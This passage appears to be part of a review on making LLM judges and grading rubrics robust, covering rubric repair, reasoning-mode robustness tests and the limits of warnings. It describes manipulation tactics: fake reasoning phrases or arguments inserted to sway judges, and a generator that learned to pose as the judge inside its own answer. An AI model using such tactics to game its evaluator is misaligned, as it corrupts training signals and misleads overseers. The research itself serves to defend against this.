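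Developers can also repair the rubric before training begins. In *Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a language model writes an answer that gets full marks despite a serious defect. For example, a rubric that checks only whether an answer names Paris as the capital of France would give full marks to an answer that also places Paris in Asia. In separate steps, the same model confirms the defect and revises the rubric to catch it. The process repeats for up to seven rounds.

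The repaired rubrics picked the better of two answers 77.1 percent of the time, compared with 70.1 percent for rubrics written in one step and 74.0 percent for the best competing method. Models trained on them also got the best results in 13 of 15 comparisons. The procedure takes many model calls for every question. The rubric will still miss any defect that the model cannot recognise, because the same model does all three jobs.

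### Longer reasoning and warnings

The remaining remedies aim to make the judge read more carefully, without changing the policy or the criteria. Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues (2025) compared Qwen3 4B with its reasoning mode on and off in *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges*. They reversed the order of the answers, made the worse answer longer, or added remarks such as a claim that 90 percent of people preferred one answer. The table shows how often the verdict stayed the same.

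| Change to the comparison | Without reasoning (%) | With reasoning (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Order of the answers | 83.4 | 91.3 |
| Claim of majority support | 86.6 | 91.8 |
| Name of the author, such as "Human Expert" | 91.2 | 93.2 |
| Author's social group | 87.8 | 93.2 |
| Irrelevant remark | 89.2 | 93.8 |
| Longer version of the worse answer | 73.9 | 83.5 |

Reasoning also raised accuracy by 10.5 percentage points while using less than twice the computation. But on safety questions, the judge was right more often with a detailed rubric and no reasoning (95.3 percent) than with reasoning (87.7 percent).

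Wang, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Evaluating Fake Reasoning Bias in Language Models*, reached a different conclusion using text that imitates reasoning. They inserted phrases such as "let me think" between a right answer and a wrong one, or added an argument for the wrong answer after both. Across 17 models, those trained to reason at length were generally easier to sway. With the short phrases, they kept their verdicts about 10 percent less often than ordinary models did. On preference questions, the accuracy of OpenAI's o1 fell from 79 to 65 percent.

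The two results are compatible because the experiments made different comparisons. Jayarao and colleagues switched reasoning on and off in the same model, which isolates its effect. Wang, Tang and colleagues compared models that also differ in other parts of their training. They also added a different kind of text, which can pass for the judge's own thoughts. In the reasoning records they examined, models treated the fake argument as their own. On factual questions, however, the reasoning models resisted fake arguments better than ordinary models, perhaps because they could work out the answer independently.

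In these tests the researchers placed the text outside the two answers, where a policy in training cannot write. But the generator in the debate experiment learned to pose as the judge inside its own answer, so a policy can find a similar tactic by itself. Developers can make this harder by clearly marking where the answer begins and ends, although a judge may still mistake the generator's words for its own.

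A warning adds only a few words to the prompt, but it only partly protected the judges that Hwang and colleagues tested, and the warning that Robinson and colleagues used did harm when the advice was good. In experiments by Wang, Tang and colleagues, warnings and requests to reconsider improved accuracy on factual questions by up to 10 percent. They did little on questions of preference, and requests to reconsider sometimes lowered the reasoning models' accuracy on those questions by 8 percent.

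A warning informs the judge that the author has a motive to persuade. To discount a justification correctly, the judge also needs data on how often that kind of justification accompanies right and wrong answers. Without those rates, it can only discount every justification more heavily, so it will reject more right answers along with the wrong ones.
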